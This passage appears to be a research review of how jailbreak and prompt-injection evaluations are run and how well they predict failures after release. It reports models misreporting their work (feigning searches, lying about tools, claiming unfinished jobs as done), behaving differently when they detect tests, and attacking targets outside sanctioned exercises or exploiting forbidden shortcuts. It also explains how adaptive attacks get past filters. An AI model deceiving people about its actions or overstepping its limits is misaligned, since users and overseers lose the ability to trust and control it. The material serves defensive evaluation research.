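In another experiment, they sent the 50 original requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 100 times each, at their software's default level of randomness. With a single answer per request, none of the three judges had counted any successes. With 100 answers, the success rate was 100% according to the check for refusal phrases, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the rate at about 42%, though without formal criteria.

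Some of the increase is real, because the model occasionally answers a request it usually refuses. But more attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is accurate enough for single answers may be too inaccurate for the best of 50. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39.5% of the time. A tester who counts a request as a success after any flagged answer could then report a success rate of nearly 40% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

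Which attack worked best also depended on the judge. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate according to the check for refusal phrases (96.0%) and the lowest according to the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to these translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

### One success or ten out of ten

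Testers can reduce false alarms by running the judge more than once. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared success rates when an attack needed one harmful verdict to count as successful and when it needed ten out of ten. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from inconsistent verdicts. The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, although the evaluation used only ten prompts.

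Monteuuis and colleagues regard the lower rates as more accurate, but requiring unanimity can discard many real failures. If a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten verdicts will be correct only about 60% of the time, so the rule would miss four in ten harmful answers. A tester can run the judge several times on each answer to label it more reliably, but should still count an attack as successful after one confirmed harmful answer if one is all the attacker needs.

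The variety of attempts also matters. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the best settings for an attack miss some requests that succeed with other settings. Fifty attempts spread over several settings can therefore expose more weaknesses than 50 with the best settings, even if the best settings have a higher success rate. A developer who repairs a model against only the best settings may leave the other weaknesses in place.

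Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the original requests with the same number of attempts as the attack. This separates the benefit of the rewriting from the benefit of trying more often, and it serves the same purpose as the random selection of tests in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In the results from Nguyen and colleagues, according to the Qwen3 judge, asking Llama 2 the original question 100 times succeeded on 50% of the requests, while the best of the eight attacks succeeded on 30% with one answer per request. A tester who compared those percentages without accounting for the number of attempts would conclude that the attack had made the requests less dangerous.

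## Do attackers who adapt find failures that a fixed set misses?

Repeated attempts help an attacker even if they are independent, and they help more if the attacker learns from each refusal. Testing with a fixed attack set doesn't include that learning.

Suppose a filter stops 98 of the 100 prompts in a fixed set. An attacker who discovers one of the two prompts that work can send it every time, so the filter's success on the other 98 no longer matters. The same failure rate would be fairly reassuring in ordinary software. A bug that affects 2% of typical inputs spoils roughly 2% of uses, because nobody chooses inputs to trigger it. Security flaws are an exception, because people do hunt for those.

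Developers can also make a fixed set too easy by training a defence on the well-known attacks in the set. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### The same defences under both kinds of attack

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. These attacks hide instructions in the emails, web pages and other outside text that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. The researchers tested seven published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used five fixed attack templates on 420 test cases and six automated adaptive methods on 40 cases. The adaptive methods observed what the agent did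 and revised the hidden instruction. The table gives the success rate of the best attack of each type.

| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel (checks the text using a hidden secret) | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 25.5% | 27.5% |
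| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign (specially trained model) | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The highest attack success rate, averaged across the seven defences, rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The change in ranking matters more than the average because a developer who relied on the fixed attacks would have chosen PIGuard over sandwiching, even though sandwiching resisted adaptive attacks much better. The ranking also reversed on Llama, where PIGuard's rate rose from 3.1% to 35.0% while sandwiching's stayed at 10.0%.

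The size of the gap is less certain. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because a simpler attack had already succeeded against the undefended model in them, and each case changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Success against the undefended model also rose by about a quarter, so part of the increase didn't come from adapting to a defence. But this can't easily explain a nearly ninefold rise for PIGuard. Averaged over all the attacks of each type, fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time without a defence and adaptive ones 32.1%. With PIGuard, the figures were 3.3% and 33.8%. The adaptive attacks therefore had an advantage only when the defence was in place, and PIGuard did not lower their average success rate.

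Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoDojo* with an attacker that needed far fewer resources. A language model had six tries at rewriting each hidden instruction, guided only by how often each version had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. Adaptive success rates, too, therefore depend on the model and the attacker's skill as well as on the defence. They also depend on what the attacker knows. The attacker in *AutoDojo* did not know which defence it faced, while *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for attackers who do know.

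The adaptive attacks also showed on which tasks PIGuard was weaker, which a fixed attack that never succeeds can't do. They succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the outside text.

Three defences that limit what the agent may do, instead of only looking for suspicious text, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. Ma and several colleagues had developed one of the three, and another made the agent noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against some weak defences, because Ma and colleagues required each new attack to differ from the old ones it started from. A real attacker would keep using an old attack that worked, so a tester needs to try both fixed and adaptive attacks.

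### Training on attacks that repeat themselves

If adaptive attacks reveal more weaknesses, they might also be better training data. To test this, He et al. rewarded an attacking model whenever it succeeded, then added its attacks to the fixed ones used to train Qwen3-4B. The attacking model converged on two patterns that worked and kept producing variations of them.

After the training, the average success rate of five kinds of unseen fixed attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A new adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%. The model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. He et al. conclude that such training stays brittle when the generated attacks cover too few strategies. That seems fair, although the training did help on average.

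To fix this, they rewarded the attacker for strategies unlike those it had already used. The adaptive search succeeded in 20 of 40 cases (50.0%) against a model trained only on fixed attacks, and in 7 of 40 (17.5%) against one trained on the more varied generated attacks. This agrees with the earlier finding by Yun and colleagues that varied training attacks protect a model better than repetitive ones.

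More successful attackers aren't necessarily more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the successful attacks from the best trained attackers were slightly less varied than those from a model without that training. Rewarding variety sometimes helped, but it also caused some training runs to collapse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

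### People who could refine their attacks

In OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy study, Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5-Mini with a version they had trained to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. They tested both models on a fixed set of human attacks from an earlier red-teaming campaign. They also paid 127 people across the United States to attack the models and refine their attempts.

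Each task was to get a model to break a rule, for example by revealing a secret number. Each person attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. For most combinations, everyone who succeeded split a $510 bounty, so the hardest ones paid the most per person and nobody had a reason to share a solution.

| System | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
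| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained version | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained version with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model did better than the original against both the fixed human attacks and people who could adapt, so the fixed set correctly showed an improvement. But it could not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. People who kept trying broke the trained model on nearly 12% of tasks, even though the success rate per attempt was only 0.4%.

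The fixed tests were more misleading about the monitor, which uses the same model to check each response for broken rules. In those tests, adding safeguards of this kind to the trained version helped little and sometimes made it worse. Human attackers succeeded in 31 of 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 of 268 with it. That drop could be due to chance, but the monitor also slowed the progress of a model that OpenAI trained to attack the system. A developer who looked only at fixed attacks might have discarded a safeguard that helps against adaptive ones.

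### People against machines

In the largest comparison, automated attacks appear to succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to trick language models into revealing protected information. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

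Users chose whether to automate, and only about 5% did. Those who wrote a program may have been more skilled or more determined, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But they also faced harder problems, because people had no reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in a few minutes. On several challenges, only one or two users automated anything.

The labels are also a problem, because Mulla and colleagues had to infer who had used automation. Their initial rules classed sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after three tries would count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so much of automation's advantage may come from persistence. People who succeeded by hand were usually faster. More than half of the "automated" cases also included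 manual work, and even a fully automated attack could follow a person's idea. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

By contrast, Nasr and colleagues report that people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same subset. More than 500 people took part in their competition, so these results don't compare one person with one machine making the same effort.

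Machines have improved since then. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacking model substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of prompt injections from a 2025 competition. The researchers kept the scenarios, removed the human attacks and had the model write its own. The model was therefore working within situations that people had devised, and the paper warns that people may find new situations or classes of attack. The comparison may also have favoured the model, because it set newly written machine attacks against saved human ones.

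### When the mutation responds

Synthetic attacks can be mutated in response to the system under test, so the weaknesses of fixed sets are not necessarily weaknesses of mutation. Ma and colleagues' method works this way, and they describe it as a kind of evolutionary search in which revising an earlier attack is like mutation. *Rainbow Teaming*, the early experiment on repairing Llama 2, also responded to the system, keeping a rewritten prompt only if it drew a more harmful answer than the prompt it replaced.

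The important divide may therefore be between fixed and responsive testing, not between synthetic and human attacks:

| | Fixed in advance | Revised after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The saved attacks that Guo and colleagues replayed | The 127 paid attackers |
| Written by machines | The rewrites by Moshood and colleagues | The adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* |

*AutoDojo* supports this view. A person wrote its fixed attack and a machine produced the adaptive ones, yet the fixed attack exposed fewer weaknesses in the filters. This suggests that human authorship is not what matters most.

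Separating the two effects would require filling all four cells of the table using the same system, goals and number of attempts, and none of these studies did that. In *AutoDojo*, the machine had six tries and kept the best, while the handwritten attack stayed the same, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts instead of feedback. A fairer control would be six rewrites produced without feedback.

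*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. It tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations of the text | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
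| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that uses the model's responses | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts six transformations of each request separately. Even if every success involved a different request, the transformations would have worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The responsive search did far better, but so did the persuasive rewrite against Opus 4.8, which used no feedback. Against Fable 5.1, the rewrite did almost as well as the search.

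About half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, before the attacker had much chance to learn from refusals. Some of the advantage of adaptive attacks must therefore come from a capable model writing a better first prompt. The comparison between the two Fable models is less reliable, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

Adapting to a defence seems to matter most when the defence has learned to recognise particular attacks, as PIGuard apparently had. It matters less when a new kind of rewriting already works on the first try. Even with feedback, an automated attacker may not try a kind of attack outside its repertoire. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing the repaired system with both unseen fixed attacks and a new adaptive attack. The fixed attacks test whether the repair extends to a stated range of attacks, and the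 adaptive attack tests whether other ways in remain.

An adaptive attacker has to search again against the model being tested rather than replay attacks from an earlier search. Guo and colleagues built one of their fixed test sets by running an adaptive attacker against an earlier version of the model and saving its prompts. Ma and colleagues have released a library of attacks that they optimised against particular models and defences. Both collections are probably harder than handwritten templates, but they are fixed sets when a developer runs them against a different model.

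## Do adversarial test results forecast failures after release?

Researchers mostly judge safety tests, fixed or adaptive, by comparing them with other tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the choice of benchmark changed how the models ranked. Scores on one benchmark, AgentHarm, correlated at 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) with resistance to jailbreaks after controlling for general knowledge. But even a perfect correlation would only show that the two tests agree. A more direct check is to predict how often a model will fail after release and then count the failures.

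In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts with what happened after release, though they didn't test mutated prompts.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method starts with recent conversations between users and a model that is already in use. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything after them in each conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking checks it against written descriptions of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking also checks a sample of the new model's replies to real users.

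Suppose the grader flags 50 of 200,000 replayed replies as harassment, which gives a forecast of 25 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 40 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6. Williams and colleagues measure errors by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so forecasts of half and twice the true rate both have an error of 2.

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these came from GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest concerned dishonest conduct, such as inventing search results.

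The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes, but they weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

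### Prompts that had caused failures before

The main alternative was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used in launch decisions. It consists of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, allowing 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall from one release to the next.

When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. For smaller changes, Challenging Prompts was correct in 9 of 14 cases and the replay in 8.

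The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases, because the two methods were both right or both wrong in the other eight. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had failed a Challenging Prompt on extremism, so the test predicted no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. This is a real weakness, since a test that every model passes can't predict a rise. But without extremism the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

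The team also tried to turn the test scores into forecasts of actual rates. For each category, it fitted

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for the three earlier models, then put in GPT-5.4's test result. The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the measured rates, all per 100,000 replies. The last column is the rate for GPT-5.2, which is the forecast of someone who assumes that nothing will change.

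| Category | Measured after release | Replay | Challenging Prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
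| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The replay was closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories, but the statistical evidence for an overall advantage is modest. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before the release and 0.047 in the final analysis. The team doesn't treat the final result as confirmatory because it had corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

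Challenging Prompts gave its worst forecast for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of those prompts and GPT-5.4 failed none, so the formula forecast a rate of 0.7 failures per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. The formula caused some of the error, because it was a line fitted to only three earlier models. But any method that relied on the test would have had to predict this small drop from a test failure rate that had fallen to zero.

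Even when the test correctly predicted an improvement, it overstated the size. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test failure rate on hate prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the real rate fell by about half. For sexual content involving minors, the test failure rate fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, while the real rate fell from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000. One plausible reason is that developers work hardest on the failures they already know about, and a test built from known failures measures those.

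A small set of hard prompts can also raise a false alarm. On the Challenging Prompts for hate, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the result came from requests to translate text containing hateful material, and its rules allow such translations.

### The assumption that nothing changes

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than the developer's guess would be without it. Over all 20 categories, the replay was not clearly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test of the main registered hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.66.

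The replay was closer than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because "no change" is almost a perfect forecast for a rate that hardly changes. Developers care most about large changes, but they can't limit the replay to the categories that will change because they don't know in advance which ones will.

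Over the nine categories in the table, predicting "no change" also scored better than the forecasts from Challenging Prompts under the study's scoring rule. Forecasts made by converting the test results into rates were therefore worse than forecasts that ignored the test. Researchers who want to show that a set of mutated prompts predicts real failures should have to show that its forecasts also beat "no change".

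The study's most impressive result, a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured rates, looks weaker when compared with the assumption of no change. The correlation was calculated on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

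The replay's least accurate forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The replay's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, where it predicted a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 207.

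Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay set-up and not from a change in what users wrote. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, reports a median error of 1.5 and largest errors of roughly ten times that.

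Real-world rates also change without a new model. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. A test that perfectly predicted a model's behaviour on fixed prompts would still miss this variation.

The replay could find failures even if its estimates of their rates were inaccurate. An automatic search through GPT-5.1's replayed replies would have found calculator hacking before the model's release, although nobody had written a test for it. But calculator hacking was fairly common and the team already knew about it, so this result is weak evidence of how often the search would catch rarer behaviours.

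### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replayed conversations may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests than written ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, in which case its results won't carry over to real use, however well the testers chose the topics. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such recognition had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

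Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by having GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own earlier runs, in a new conversation, and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

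A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during the test, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was in an alignment test. These signs appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The team also searched for any reasoning about how somebody would grade or monitor the model, and found it in 62% to 76% of runs in the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

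The traditional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and question answering. None was a collection of jailbreaks, so the figure of nearly 100% doesn't apply to mutated prompts.

If a model refuses a prompt because it looks like a well-known jailbreak, it will probably refuse the same prompt from a real user, and the test result is sound. The result is misleading only if the model's behaviour depends on believing that no real user is there. That belief could also make a model behave worse. When the UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behaviour was due to the model suspecting that the targets were fake.

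A model can still suspect that it is being tested when the test replays real work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Coding tasks are harder to replay than chats because the model runs commands, and another model has to invent believable results. A judge that saw the original and replayed versions side by side mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

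GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay and Astra received 34, a drop of 53%. The drop was about 57% in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. Astra might still have behaved better because it noticed the test more often without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### WildChat as a public substitute

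Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the failure rates after release.

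Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but a developer who relied on them to choose between two versions of a model would often choose wrongly.

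Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and examined where WildChat fails. Its prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Most WildChat conversations are short (about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages), and they include few situations in which a model could make such a claim.

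Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply showed any misbehaviour. They compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses entirely synthetic conversations to search for serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

This is some of the best evidence that synthetic tests can put models in the right order. The conversations had almost nothing in common, yet the rankings were nearly identical. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as whether a model makes things up or goes along with bad requests too easily. The models also came from different companies and periods, so they may have differed enough to be easy to rank. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured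 OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI model gave almost the same order. Nobody has compared either ranking of the other companies' models with their failures after release.

### Ordinary conversations and deliberate attacks

Mutated prompts might forecast failures better or worse than Challenging Prompts did. Challenging Prompts have the advantage of being written by real users, but a mutation tool can produce variations that users haven't tried yet. The 54% figure comes from one set of selected real conversations, so it can't be used as a score for synthetic attacks.

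The study also measured something different from an attack success rate. Most ChatGPT users aren't attacking it, and the rates in the table are shares of all replies. If a share q of messages are attacks of some kind and a share s of those succeed, then

failures per 100,000 replies = 100,000 × q × s.

The measured rate for violent wrongdoing, 15.9 per 100,000 messages, would result if one message in 1,000 were an attack and 15.9% of attacks succeeded, or if one in 100 were an attack and 1.59% succeeded. A set of mutated prompts can at best estimate the share of attacks that succeed. For this reason, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that testers should combine benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs before comparing risks.

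A replay avoids the problem for ordinary use, because the sampled conversations already contain attacks in roughly the proportion users send them. But a replay can't separate q from s either.

A replay also cannot include an attacker's response to the new model. The recorded messages are reactions to the old model, and the replay stops after one new reply, so a refusal counts as a safe answer even if the attacker would have kept trying. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting misbehaviour across all conversations, where persistent attackers have little effect on the overall rate.

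The sample may also miss many attackers. It leaves out conversations with attached files, conversations held through other software, conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use them to improve its models, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime has reason to choose.

The clearest gap in replaying past conversations is rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A model used by hundreds of millions of people could produce many such failures, and even one could be catastrophic if it involved, for example, instructions for a weapon. Testers could replay more of the risky conversations and reweight the results, but this wouldn't reveal a danger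 that no earlier conversation could have triggered.

For these reasons, OpenAI presents the replay as a complement to red teaming. Its card for GPT-6 Astra still includes a fixed set of jailbreaks generated by attacker models, which is much closer to a set of mutated prompts than anything in the forecasting study. OpenAI warns that earlier models' results on these prompts don't represent their performance on real traffic, because the attackers designed the prompts to break those earlier models.

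### Tests built from incidents

Developers can also build a test from a failure that happened in use. This resembles Meta's practice of planting faults like those its developers had found before.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. During limited use by employees, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and used them to improve the model. The company reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

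A better score came with fewer problems outside the test, as a tester would hope, but OpenAI gives no figures for this relationship. The company also changed the model's training and added a monitor that could pause the model, so the safer behaviour may have had several causes. The problem was a model overstepping its instructions while doing legitimate work, with no outside attacker.

The Astra card shows how narrow such a test can be. OpenAI built one after an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face and centered on very difficult hacking exercises. The test places a forbidden shortcut next to a hacking exercise that may be impossible to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this situation, so the improvement carried over from other training.

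In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade it more explicitly. A developer who had only the earlier test, where the rate was zero, might have concluded that the problem was solved. OpenAI cautions that the zero rate doesn't establish that Astra will respect limits elsewhere.

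Testers who use a real incident as a seed know it is realistic, which they can't know about invented requests. But incidents include only the failures that somebody noticed.

### Later attacks as the test

No published study appears to score models on mutated prompts before release and then compare the scores with attacks recorded afterwards. In the closest study, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used attacks that people wrote. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, then trained a filter on the first month and ran it on the later months.

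The filter missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A forecast based on the early result would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about 27, although the filter still caught 94.5% of the attacks. That decline is modest for a company that wants to stop most copies of popular jailbreaks, but large for one that has to stop every serious attack.

Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the filter could keep up by retraining every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked less well against entirely new attacks. A different detector, which extracted the suspected jailbreak and tested it on other harmful questions, missed 4.1% of attacks overall but caught some machine-made attacks that the retrained filter had missed.

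These attacks are easier to predict than the ones developers worry about most. Piet and colleagues included only single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter. For some of the data, they had to simulate how often people used each jailbreak. They did this by sampling from a public website in proportion to users' votes, so a jailbreak with many votes appears often even if few people sent it to a chatbot.

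A developer could use its own records to run the missing study, following much the same procedure as Williams and colleagues. It would score each new model on a fixed set of mutated prompts, register a forecast of which kinds of attack would become more or less successful, and have people label a sample of real attacks after the release. To test whether mutation improved the forecasts, it would also make them from the unmutated seed prompts and from the previous model's record. It would have to count attempts as well as successes, because a drop in successful attacks could mean that the model had become safer or that attackers had moved to another model.
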